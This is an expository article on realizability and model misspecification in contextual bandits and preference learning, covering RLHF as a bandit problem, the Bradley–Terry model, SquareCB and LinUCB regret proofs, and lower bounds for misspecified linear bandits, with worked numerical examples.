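# Realizability and model misspecification in contextual bandits and preference learning

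## Learning to choose from rewards and from comparisons, and what realizability assumes

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice. Each time, a learner sees some information about the case at hand, picks one of several actions, and receives a reward for the action it picked. Preference learning replaces the reward with a judgement that one option is better than another. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models to give the answers people prefer. Most of the theory of contextual bandits and preference learning assumes realizability, meaning that the true function behind the rewards or judgements is one of the candidates the learner searches. This assumption rarely holds exactly. Its failure is called model misspecification, and the harm depends on how the true function differs from the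 candidates and by how much.

### The bandit protocol and its two benchmarks

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a doctor as their running example. In round t of T, the doctor reads a patient's history (the context x_t), chooses one of A treatments (the action a_t), and observes how well it worked (the reward r_t, a number between 0 and 1). She never finds out what the other treatments would have done for that patient, so her data depend on her own choices, and she may never correct her misjudgment of a treatment that she drops after two unlucky cases. The contexts can arrive in any order, even one that an adversary picks, but the rewards come from a fixed distribution that depends only on the context and the action. Her choice doesn't affect which patient comes next; if it did, this would be a full reinforcement learning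 problem.

Write f*(x, a) for the mean reward of action a in context x. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context, and the best policy of all, π*, picks the action with the highest f* every time. Regret is the reward the learner gives up relative to a benchmark. With π* as the benchmark it is

Reg = Σ_t [ f*(x_t, π*(x_t)) − f*(x_t, a_t) ].

The other common benchmark is the best policy within some class Π that the analyst has fixed. Agnostic algorithms, which assume nothing about the reward model, use this benchmark, as *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) notes when contrasting such results with its own. The two benchmarks can differ widely. Suppose two kinds of patient arrive equally often. Treatment A succeeds for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and treatment B for 20% and 70%. The best policy, π*, matches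 treatment to patient and succeeds 80% of the time. If Π contains only the rules "A for everyone" and "B for everyone", its best member succeeds 50% of the time. A doctor who always prescribes A therefore has no regret against Π, but has 300 fewer successes per thousand patients than π*.

### The function class

A learner could treat every context as a separate problem. For K distinct contexts, A actions and T rounds, Foster and Rakhlin bound the regret of doing so by order √(AKT), up to logarithmic factors. With ten treatments, a million possible histories and a million rounds, the bound is about three million, while failing in every round would give a regret of only one million. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, because the doctor sees almost every history for the first time. She needs some way to apply what she learned from similar patients.

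The function class F supplies it. F is a set of candidate functions f(x, a), for instance all weighted sums of some list of patient features, and the learner looks for a member that predicts the rewards. For a finite class the best possible rate is √(AT log|F|), with no dependence on the number of contexts. A million candidates give a regret of roughly 12,000 in the example above, leaving out constants. What buys this is the realizability assumption:

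there is a function f in F such that f(x, a) = E[r | x, a] for every context x and every action a.

In other words, f* is in F. The condition restricts only the mean reward, so the noise around it can have any shape within the allowed range. But the condition is demanding because the equality must hold for every action, including treatments that no sensible doctor would choose.

Suppose Π consists of the policies that always choose the highest-valued action under some f in F. Realizability then also makes the two benchmarks agree, because π* comes from f* and so belongs to Π. The benchmarks can also agree without realizability. F may omit f* but contain a function that gets every value wrong and still ranks the best action first in every context, in which case π* is in Π.

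### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

For many tasks nobody can write down a reward, and people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on such judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a score that predicted their picks, and the agent learned to earn a high score.

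Different people pick differently. The labelers who produced the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A model of comparisons therefore has to output a probability, and the usual form is

P(y beats y' | x) = Φ( r(x, y) − r(x, y') ),

where r is a score and Φ is the link function, an increasing function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, with Φ(0) = ½. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, takes the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) as the link. A lead of 1 in score then means a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 5 means 99.3%. Put the other way round, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in scores, which is why *Mind the Gap* (2026) can show that under this model the ideal scoring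 function is the true reward itself.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that comparisons therefore determine the score at best up to such a shift. Realizability for comparisons thus assumes both that the link is correct and that some score in the class matches the true score up to a shift for each prompt.

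### RLHF as a contextual bandit

In RLHF the context is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The InstructGPT paper calls its training set-up a "bandit environment", in which each episode ends after the model responds to one prompt and receives a reward. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes RLHF the same way, with all strings up to a maximum length as the action set. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^470 responses of a hundred tokens each, so a function class is unavoidable.

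The developers first fit a reward model to human comparisons, then use it instead of a person to reward each response. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. The reward model was a language model that outputs a single number, and training minimised −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the response the labeler preferred and y_l is the other. Minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation for the Bradley–Terry model.

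The policy comes next. Simply maximising the fitted reward would push the model towards whatever odd responses the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ].

The expectations run over prompts and over the responses that π gives. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the maximiser in closed form:

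π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is called the Gibbs form. It follows in two steps. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Putting that back into the objective, for a single prompt, leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x) ).

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π = π*.

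Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them with probabilities 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. At β = 10, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30, close to those of the reference policy. A response that the reference policy never gives also has probability zero under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

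The Gibbs form does not need realizability. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that the true reward defines the optimal policy, whatever class the learner uses to approximate that reward (they write η for 1/β). The learner can only put its fitted reward into the formula instead. The formula does assume that the maximisation runs over all policies, but a language model is limited to those its parameters can produce.

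### Four kinds of misspecification

RLHF thus has more places than a plain bandit where the truth can fall outside the model class. Four of these are worth distinguishing because each needs a different fix.

**The score class is too small.** A true reward exists and the link is right, but no member of the class equals that reward. Hong and colleagues describe the typical case as a linear class used when the reward depends on interactions between features. Suppose people prefer short answers to factual questions and long answers to requests for stories. In each case the preferred length has a reward 2 higher, so 88% of judgements favour it. Suppose also that the class contains only scores that give length the same weight for every prompt. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the best weight is zero, and the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair, which more data will not change.

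**The link function is wrong.** Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, explains the link through random utility. In this model, a person's impression of each response is its true reward plus a random shock, and the person picks the response with the larger total. The distribution of the difference between the shocks determines the link. Logistic differences give the Bradley–Terry model, and normal differences give the probit model. Christiano and colleagues had already modified the logistic link in 2017 by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, regardless of the reward gap. Under that assumption, a true gap of 5 produces a win rate of 94.4% instead of 99.3%. Applying the plain logistic link to 94.4% gives an estimated gap of 2.8, and no true gap can produce an estimate above 2.94.

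Assuming the wrong noise distribution can bias some estimates but not others. In simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), a Bradley–Terry model was fitted to data with normal noise. Its estimate of one item's score was off by more than 0.16 on average, while an estimator that did not assume a particular noise distribution had almost no bias. The Bradley–Terry estimates of how the items' measured features affect the outcome were still unbiased. When the noise was logistic, as Bradley–Terry assumes, the Bradley–Terry fit was usually better than the other estimator.

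**No scalar reward fits the comparisons.** Three annotators rank responses A, B and C from best to worst as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each annotator is consistent, but their pooled comparisons favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. Under any increasing link, a scalar reward that fits these majorities would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Pukdee and colleagues give the exact condition for the Bradley–Terry case, which is that a score exists if and only if some positive function h makes the odds of y over y' equal to h(x, y)/h(x, y') for every pair that occurs in the data. The product of these odds around any cycle must be 1, and here it is 8. Failing this test does not by itself show which assumption is wrong, because data from the annotators who answer at random 10% of the time fail it too. If A's reward exceeds B's by 5 and B's exceeds C's by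 5, the observed odds are about 17 to 1 for each of those pairs. A Bradley–Terry score would then need odds of about 284 to 1 for A over C, but the data show 19 to 1. A reward does exist in this case, and it could be recovered with a link function that accounts for the random answers.

**The policy class cannot express the optimal policy.** Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and chooses the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. For every θ, the product of the first two probabilities equals the square of the third. In the Gibbs optimum for these rewards at β = 1, computed above, that product is 0.163 and that square is 0.008, so no value of θ produces the optimum.

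This failure harms even a learner that knows the reward exactly. Kallus states the missing condition as a separate assumption, policy realizability, which requires that some policy in the class equal π*. This assumption matters most for direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Uniform and average misspecification

Saying that f* is outside F leaves open how far outside. The uniform misspecification level is the smallest ε for which some f in F satisfies

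|f(x, a) − f*(x, a)| ≤ ε for every context x and every action a.

(Strictly it is an infimum, since a class may approach its best error without attaining it.) Hong and colleagues carry the same measure, squared, over to the KL-regularised problem. Foster, Gentile and colleagues, who work with losses in place of rewards, define a weaker one over the contexts that the learner actually meets:

ε_avg = min over f in F of √( (1/T) Σ_t max_a ( f(x_t, a) − f*(x_t, a) )² ).

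The average level never exceeds the uniform level and can be far smaller. Suppose three actions have mean rewards of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, except in one round out of 10,000, when a different context raises the third action's mean reward to 1.0. Let F contain only functions that give each action the same value in every context. The worst-case error is smallest when the third action is assigned 0.6, halfway between 0.2 and 1.0, so the uniform level is 0.4. The average error is smallest when the third action is assigned about 0.2001, which gives an average level of 0.008, one-fiftieth of the uniform level.

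The smaller number is more informative for decisions here. A learner that acts on the average fit always takes the first action and loses 0.5 once in 10,000 rounds. A learner that acts on the function with the smallest worst-case error may well take the third action every time, because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, and so lose 0.3 in nearly every round.

The average measure still takes the worst case over actions in each context. If the rare context came up in half of all rounds, the average level would also be 0.4, even for a learner that never chose the third action.

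Both numbers compare F with f*, which is unknown, and Foster and colleagues remark that neither appears to be estimable without it. Earlier algorithms mostly took ε as an input and explored more cautiously when it was large, which requires knowing in advance how wrong the model is.

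## Where contextual bandit proofs use realizability

Proving a regret bound requires relating a learner's prediction error to the reward it loses by acting on its predictions. Some proofs use realizability in only one step of this argument, while others use it in every round. This difference matters when realizability fails, because the steps that don't depend on it remain valid.

### One round of SquareCB

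Foster and Rakhlin (2020) introduced the SquareCB algorithm in *Beyond UCB*, with a proof that uses the assumption only once. SquareCB relies on an online regression oracle, a routine that predicts the outcome for a given context and action, then receives the true outcome before the next case. The paper uses losses between 0 and 1 rather than rewards, so lower is better, and f*(x, a) is for now the mean loss of action a in context x. With K actions, each round goes as follows.

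1. A context arrives, and the oracle predicts a loss ŷ(a) for every action a.
2. The algorithm finds the action b with the lowest predicted loss. It gives every other action the probability 1/(μ + γ(ŷ(a) − ŷ(b))), and b gets whatever is left.
3. The algorithm draws an action from these probabilities and observes its loss.
4. The oracle receives the context, the action and the loss, and updates.

The rule in step 2 is inverse gap weighting, which Abe and Long introduced in 1999 for linear models. Suppose K = 3, the predicted losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, γ = 20 and μ = 3. The second action's predicted loss is 0.1 higher than the first's, so its probability is 1/(3 + 2) = 0.20. The third's is 0.4 higher, so its probability is 1/(3 + 8) ≈ 0.09, which leaves 0.71 for the first. Raising γ to 200 would give the first action probability 0.94, and γ = 0 would give each action one third. Setting μ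 = K caps the probability of every other action at 1/K, so b always has probability at least 1/K.

A simpler rule, ε-greedy, picks a uniformly random action with probability ε and the apparent best action otherwise. It therefore tries the third action as often as the second, although the third looks much worse. The later monograph by Foster and Rakhlin bounds the regret of ε-greedy by order (KT² log|F|)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this is about 52,000 for ten treatments, a million rounds and a million candidate functions, while the best possible rate gives about 12,000.

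### The inequality that holds for any true function

The first half of the proof looks at a single round. Let s be the action that is truly best, let p(a) be the probability that the algorithm gives action a, and let u(a) = ŷ(a) − ŷ(b) be the predicted gap. The context stays fixed, so f*(a) can stand for f*(x, a). Adding and subtracting the predictions splits the expected regret into three parts:

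Σ p(a) f*(a) − f*(s) = [ Σ p(a) u(a) − u(s) ] + Σ_{a≠s} p(a) ( f*(a) − ŷ(a) ) + (1 − p(s)) ( ŷ(s) − f*(s) ).

The sum in the square bracket is the expected regret from exploration if the predictions were right. Each action other than b contributes u(a)/(K + γu(a)), which is less than 1/γ, so the bracket is at most (K − 1)/γ − u(s).

The other two parts are prediction errors. Any number z satisfies z ≤ (γ/4)z² + 1/γ, because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. By this inequality, the second part is at most γ/4 times the squared errors on the actions other than s, plus 1/γ. By the same inequality with γp(s) in place of γ, the third part is at most γ/4 times p(s) times the squared error on s, plus 1/(γp(s)).

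That last term could be very large, since the algorithm may badly misjudge the best action and hardly ever try it. Inverse gap weighting prevents this. If s is not b, then 1/p(s) = K + γu(s), so 1/(γp(s)) = K/γ + u(s), and the u(s) cancels the −u(s) in the bracket. (If s is b, then u(s) = 0 and p(s) is at least 1/K, which gives the same bound.) Adding everything up,

expected regret in the round ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) Σ p(a) ( ŷ(a) − f*(a) )².

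If the third action's true loss in the example is 0 instead of 0.6, and the other two predictions are correct, the expected regret is 0.71 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20. On the right-hand side, 2K/γ is 0.30 and the error term is 5 × 0.09 × 0.36 ≈ 0.16, for a total of 0.46.

This argument doesn't use the class F. The inequality holds for every set of true losses between 0 and 1, and Foster and Rakhlin point out that an adversary could choose new losses each round. They also show that no way of choosing probabilities can reduce the 2K/γ term below (1 − 1/K)/γ, so the dependence on 1/γ is unavoidable.

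### The step that needs f* in F

What remains is to bound the squared errors, and here the proof needs the oracle's guarantee. Write ŷ_t for the oracle's prediction for the action taken in round t and ℓ_t for the loss that followed. The oracle guarantees

Σ_t ( ŷ_t − ℓ_t )² − min over f in F of Σ_t ( f(x_t, a_t) − ℓ_t )² ≤ Reg_Sq(T).

In other words, the oracle predicts the losses almost as well as the best function in F in hindsight. For a finite class, some oracles achieve Reg_Sq(T) ≤ 2 log|F|. This guarantee is about predicting noisy losses, but the inequality above depends on the distance from the predictions to f*.

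Since ℓ_t has mean f*, the expected value of (ŷ_t − ℓ_t)² − (f* − ℓ_t)² is (ŷ_t − f*)². Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Predicting 0.5 has an expected squared loss of 0.25, and predicting 0.3 has one of 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is (0.5 − 0.3)². So the total squared error against f* is the oracle's total squared loss minus that of f*, apart from random fluctuation. The proof uses realizability, the assumption that f* is in F, only to bound this difference. Under that assumption, the oracle's guarantee covers the comparison with f*, so the difference is at most Reg_Sq(T).

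If f* is outside F, the oracle can meet its guarantee while its total squared error keeps growing. In the same example, if every function in F predicts 0.5, an oracle that always predicts 0.5 has zero regret against F but adds 0.04 to the total squared error every round. The per-round inequality then gives a regret bound that is linear in T.

With f* in F, the rest is bookkeeping. A concentration inequality takes care of the random fluctuation and shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error is at most 2 Reg_Sq(T) + 16 log(2/δ). Summing the per-round inequality over T rounds and choosing γ = √( KT / (Reg_Sq(T) + log(2/δ)) ) gives the final bound:

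Reg ≤ 4√( KT · Reg_Sq(T) ) + 8√( KT · log(2/δ) ).

For ten treatments, a million rounds, a million candidates and δ = 1%, the regret bound is about 125,000. That is ten times what the rate alone gives, but only an eighth of the worst possible regret. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the contexts.

Realizability also limits how many times the oracle can repeat a mistake. With the probabilities worked out above, predicting 0.6 for the third action when its true loss is 0 adds 0.033 to the expected squared error each round. With a million candidates and δ = 1%, this error can total at most about 140, so the oracle can repeat that mistake for at most about 4,300 rounds.

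An online oracle must predict well even when actions depend on its own earlier predictions, which ordinary least squares doesn't guarantee. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) solved an open problem by showing that an offline oracle, which fits a finished dataset, can give the same rate. Its algorithm, FALCON, uses inverse gap weighting in epochs that double in length and fits each epoch's model to data from the previous epoch, so a million rounds need about 20 fits. Unlike the online approach, it requires contexts to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The offline oracle's guarantee again bounds the distance to f*, so the proof uses realizability in the same way as before.

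### Optimism and confidence sets

Many bandit algorithms instead explore by judging each action by the highest reward it could plausibly have. Foster and Rakhlin describe a general recipe, stated for rewards, so higher is better. In each round, the learner finds the function in F that best fits the past rewards. It then forms a confidence set of all functions in F whose total squared error on those rewards is within 8 log(|F|/δ) of the best fit's. An action's upper confidence bound is the highest value that any function in the set gives it, and the learner picks the action with the highest bound. LinUCB is the version for linear functions.

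The regret proof requires f* to be in the confidence set in every round. The best action's true reward is then at most its upper bound, which is at most the upper bound of the chosen action. So the round's regret is at most the gap between the highest and lowest values that functions in the set assign to the chosen action. The learner can compute this gap, and for linear classes the gaps shrink fast enough to keep total regret low.

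If f* is outside F, it can't be in the set, and the computed gap no longer bounds the learner's loss. Suppose treatment A has a mean reward of 0.5 for everyone, while treatment B has 0.9 for half the patients and 0.2 for the other half. F assigns each treatment a single value for all patients. As data on B accumulate, the set's interval for B's value narrows around the average of 0.55 and excludes both true values. The learner then gives B to everyone. The computed gap goes to zero, but the learner loses 0.15 per patient compared with a policy that gives each patient the better treatment.

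The data in that example stay representative, but a learner's own choices can make them unrepresentative, as Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021) show in *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability*. In their example, the context x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Action 1 has a mean reward of 0 for x up to 0.5 and 1 above it, and action 2 always has a mean reward of 0.5. The best linear fit to action 1 over all contexts is −0.25 + 1.5x. This line can't match the step, but it crosses 0.5 exactly where the step is, so a learner that acted on it would make no mistakes.

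They ran LinUCB on this problem, updating the model after every 100 observations. After a few hundred observations, the fitted lines were close to the best ones and regret was small. LinUCB then mostly chose action 1 when x was above 0.5, where that action's reward is 1, so nearly all new data on action 1 came from the flat upper part of the step. The fitted line drifted away from the one that had worked, and average regret per round over 100 simulations rose again. If all the data came from the optimal policy, the fit for action 1 would be a constant 1, and the learner would choose action 1 everywhere and lose 0.25 per round on average.

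This is a constructed problem, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show that LinUCB can fail even when the approximation error is arbitrarily small. In the cases they construct, given data from the optimal policy, LinUCB's confidence intervals tighten around a policy with high regret.

Optimism can fail even when realizability holds. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) extends LinUCB to general function classes using a regression oracle, and proves low regret under certain assumptions about the distribution of the data. It also gives an example where regret is linear without those assumptions. The example has N contexts and two actions, with noiseless rewards of 0.5 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. The function class contains the true reward function and N others.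 The i-th of these matches the true function except in the i-th context, where it predicts 0 for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

When context i first appears, the i-th false function has fitted all the earlier data perfectly, so it is still in the confidence set. This makes the bad action's upper bound 1, while the good action's is 0.5, so the learner picks the bad action. This happens with every new context, so over a million rounds with a million different contexts, the regret is 500,000. SquareCB's regret bound for the same problem, including constants and with δ = 1%, is about 56,000.

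The true function never leaves the confidence set in this example. The learner explores too much because nothing it learns in one context rules out the false function for the next. Optimistic algorithms therefore need both realizability and a function class in which past data determine most new predictions. One such condition is a bound on the eluder dimension, which measures how often functions that fit the earlier points can still differ at a new one, and linear classes satisfy it.

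### Agnostic algorithms

Agnostic algorithms, which compete with the best policy in a class Π, assume only that pairs of contexts and losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner can estimate how a policy would have done, without any assumption about f*, by dividing each observed loss by the probability with which it chose the action and recording zero for the actions it didn't choose. For example, if it chooses an action with probability 0.2 and the loss is 0.5, it records 2.5 one time in five and zero otherwise, so the average is the true loss of 0.5.

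Langford and Zhang's epoch-greedy algorithm of 2008 explores at random in some rounds and follows the policy that looks best on those rounds in the others. Its regret grows as T^(2/3), for much the same reason as that of ε-greedy. Dudík, Hsu and colleagues took another approach in *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011), in which the learner draws its actions from a distribution over whole policies and recomputes that distribution as data come in. Computing it is hard enough that researchers nicknamed the approach "the Monster", hence the title of *Taming the Monster* (2014) by Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues. Their algorithm has a regret against the best policy in Π of order

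√( KT log|Π| ),

which matches the rate under realizability with Π in place of F. It needs about √(KT/log|Π|) calls to an oracle over the whole run, or roughly 850 for ten actions, a million rounds and a million policies, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The difficulty is that the oracle must solve cost-sensitive classification, which means finding the policy in Π with the smallest total loss, given a list of contexts with a loss for every action. Suppose the policies choose between two treatments by checking whether a weighted sum of patient features is positive. A small change in the weights usually changes nobody's treatment, so the total loss stays flat and then jumps when a patient's treatment changes. An algorithm that adjusts the weights gradually therefore has no slope to follow. Checking every way such a rule can divide n patients using d features is also impractical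 when d is large, because the number of divisions grows roughly as n^d. Least squares over linear functions, by contrast, can be solved with a formula.

Foster and Rakhlin note that cost-sensitive classification is intractable even for simple classes, so implementations replace the oracle with heuristics. The regret bound then no longer applies to the implemented algorithm. Least squares also has no closed-form solution for neural networks, but practitioners can apply gradient methods to it directly.

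### What each approach guarantees when the class is poor

In the earlier example with two kinds of patient, where Π contains only "A for everyone" and "B for everyone", the agnostic bound over a million patients is about 1,200, ignoring constants. The learner is therefore nearly sure to come close to the 50% success rate of the best policy in Π, but it has no guarantee of getting closer to the 80% of π*. If SquareCB uses the matching function class, with one value per treatment, f* is outside F and the bound above doesn't apply, whether the benchmark is π* or the best policy in Π.

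The agnostic approach looks better on the step-function problem. Let Π contain the 999 rules of the form "action 1 if x is above c, otherwise action 2", with c running from 0.001 to 0.999. These rules include the best of all possible policies, so the agnostic bound of about 3,700 over a million rounds (again without constants) limits regret against that policy. No linear function matches the rewards, and if LinUCB ended up choosing action 1 everywhere, it would lose 250,000 over the same rounds.

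An agnostic learner needs only a class that contains a good policy. Realizability-based proofs make the much stronger assumption that the class contains the true reward function, but the resulting regression problem is usually computationally tractable.

### How the two families have done in practice

Early experiments favoured regression-based algorithms. In 2018, Foster and colleagues tested their optimistic algorithm against both realizability-based and agnostic methods and reported that it typically did as well or better. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford ran a broader comparison that year in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*. According to Foster and Rakhlin, in both studies the regression-based optimistic algorithm usually beat algorithms that rely on a classification oracle, across a range of datasets.

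These results are weaker evidence about realizability than they may seem. The agnostic methods ran with heuristic oracles, so their losses may be due to poor optimisation as much as to anything about the assumption. The winning algorithm has linear regret in the example above, which suggests that the datasets contained nothing like that example. Both comparisons also predate SquareCB by two years.

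Practice has since moved the same way. In 2020 Foster and Rakhlin wrote that, as far as they knew, no general-purpose algorithm with provably optimal regret had reached a large-scale deployment. Their later monograph calls regression-based methods standard. SquareCB now ships in Meta's Pearl library and in Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer. Foster and Rakhlin also list documented uses of SquareCB or inverse gap weighting at Uber, Adyen and Expedia. Ease of use is one obvious reason among many for companies to choose SquareCB, since it works with whatever regression model they already have. Probably none of those models contains the true reward function exactly.

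## How regret grows when the reward model is wrong

Suppose every function in F is wrong, but one of them, f̄, is within ε of f* for every context and action. A learner that knew f̄ and always chose the action with the highest f̄ value would lose at most 2ε per round, because f̄ can overestimate the chosen action by at most ε and underestimate the best one by at most ε. A learner that has to find f̄ from its own data can lose much more per round, with ε multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of actions or features.

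### The price of an error in SquareCB

The first step of the SquareCB proof bounds each round's expected regret by 2K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared distance between the predictions and f*. That step holds for any f*, so only the second step, which bounds the total squared distance, has to change. The oracle's guarantee covers every function in F, including f̄, so the total squared loss of the predictions is at most that of f̄ plus Reg_Sq(T).

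Now subtract the total squared loss of f* from both sides and take expectations. The left side becomes the total squared distance from the predictions to f*, as before. On the right, f̄ does worse than f* by (f̄ − f*)² in each round, which is at most ε². So

E Σ_t ( ŷ_t − f*(x_t, a_t) )² ≤ Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T.

Putting this into the per-round inequality and summing gives an expected regret of at most 2KT/γ + (γ/4)(Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T). The best choice of γ is √( 8KT / (Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T) ), which makes the two terms equal:

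E[Reg] ≤ √( 2KT · (Reg_Sq(T) + ε²T) ) ≤ √( 2KT · Reg_Sq(T) ) + ε√(2K) · T.

The first term is the ordinary cost of learning. The second is the price of misspecification, and it grows in proportion to T.

Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound with these constants for a case where an adversary picks each loss within ε of a function in F. Their theorem for random losses has larger constants, 2√(KT · Reg_Sq(T)) + 5ε√K · T, because its proof measures prediction errors from f̄, and switching between f̄ and f* adds to the bound. With ten actions and ε = 0.05, ε√K is 0.16. The ε term per round is then 0.22 in the derivation above and 0.79 in the theorem for random losses, which is close to the worst possible loss of 1.

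With a million rounds and a million candidate functions, Reg_Sq(T) is about 28, the learning term is about 23,500, and the misspecification term is about 224,000. The two terms are equal at about 11,000 rounds, so a misspecification error of 0.05 does little harm in a short run but dominates in a long one.

To get this bound, the learner must explore more. The best γ is now about 180, compared with 1,700 under realizability, so an action that looks 0.1 worse than the best has a 3.6% chance of being chosen instead of 0.6%. A longer run would barely raise γ, which can never exceed √(8K)/ε. If the learner kept γ at 1,700, the bound would exceed a million and guarantee nothing.

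The bound holds against every policy, including those that no function in F induces, and the size of F affects only the learning term. The proof uses the errors of f̄ only in contexts that occur, so Foster and colleagues show that the average misspecification level can replace the uniform one. In the earlier example with three actions and one unusual context in 10,000, this cuts the misspecification term from 0.98 to 0.02 per round.

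### One wrong action is enough

The √K factor makes the SquareCB bound useless when there are thousands of actions. Linear algorithms avoid this factor by using features to infer the rewards of actions they haven't tried. When rewards are exactly linear in d features, their regret is of order d√T, regardless of the number of actions.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, study a fixed set of actions without contexts. They show that any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T on every linear problem, up to logarithmic factors, must have regret proportional to T on some problem where a single action departs from the linear model.

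The proof starts from a linear problem with many bad actions. Suppose d = 5 and T is a million, so the regret may be at most 5,000, ignoring constants. One action has a mean reward of 0, and 5,000 others have means of −0.5. The learner can therefore choose bad actions at most 10,000 times, so it tries at least one of them no more than twice on average.

If that action's mean reward is raised to 0.5, it becomes the best action. The learner's data don't reflect the change until it tries the action, and one or two noisy rewards are weak evidence. With a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows, the learner still rarely tries the action and loses at least 0.5 in nearly every round.

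An algorithm that ignores the features avoids this problem. The standard one, UCB, applies optimism to each action separately. Its regret is of order √(NT) for N actions, or about 71,000 here, whether or not the rewards are linear. That is fourteen times the linear algorithm's regret when the rewards are linear.

Errors spread over all the actions can be just as harmful. Ghosh and colleagues prove that OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB, can have linear regret with two actions and one feature. Suppose the feature is 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, so under the model the second reward is twice the first. If the true rewards are −0.8 and −0.5, every fit has a negative weight and predicts a higher reward for the first action. Once its confidence interval is narrow, the algorithm chooses the first action every time and loses 0.3 per round.

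One remedy is to test for linearity first. The learner samples d + 1 actions and checks whether the linear model fits them, then commits to OFUL if it does and UCB if it doesn't. This test catches errors that affect most actions, but it doesn't protect against an error in a single action. With d = 5 and 5,000 actions, for example, a sample of six will almost certainly miss that action.

### A good action hidden among many

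The exceptional action in that proof has a reward far from the linear prediction. But a small error can also hide a good action if the features have enough dimensions. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows this by adapting a construction by Du and colleagues.

The construction relies on the fact that high-dimensional spaces contain a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If d is at least 8 log(k)/c², we can choose unit feature vectors for k actions so that their pairwise inner products are all at most c in absolute value. For 10,000 actions and c = 0.2, 1,843 dimensions are enough.

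Suppose one of these actions, a*, has a reward of 0.25 and all the others have a reward of 0. The linear function whose weight vector is 0.25 times the features of a* predicts exactly 0.25 for a*. For any other action, it predicts 0.25 times an inner product of at most 0.2, which is within 0.05 of the true reward of 0. The rewards are therefore linear up to an error of ε = 0.05.

The same argument works whichever action is a*, so the features don't help the learner find it, and each unsuccessful trial rules out only one action. Even without noise, a learner needs about 5,000 trials on average to find the good action. In a run of 5,000 rounds, it wastes 3,750 of them on average, for a regret of about 940, or 0.19 per round, which is nearly four times ε.

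The largest reward that can be hidden in this way is

ε · √( d / (8 log k) ).

Regret grows with √d because more dimensions allow the feature vectors to be closer to perpendicular. The linear function that gives a* its high value then assigns values closer to zero to the other actions, so a* can be worth more before those values exceed ε.

Finding an action closer to the best is far harder. The learner in the example is looking for an action within 5ε of the best. The lower bound of Lattimore and colleagues implies that, in the same 1,843 dimensions, some problems with enough actions need about 5 × 10²⁴ trials to find one within 2ε.

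Regret in this construction grows linearly in T only while the number of actions is comparable to the number of rounds. With 10,000 actions and no noise, the search ends after at most 10,000 rounds, and later rounds add no regret. The result therefore matters most for problems such as recommendation from a large catalogue, where trying every item once would take too many rounds.

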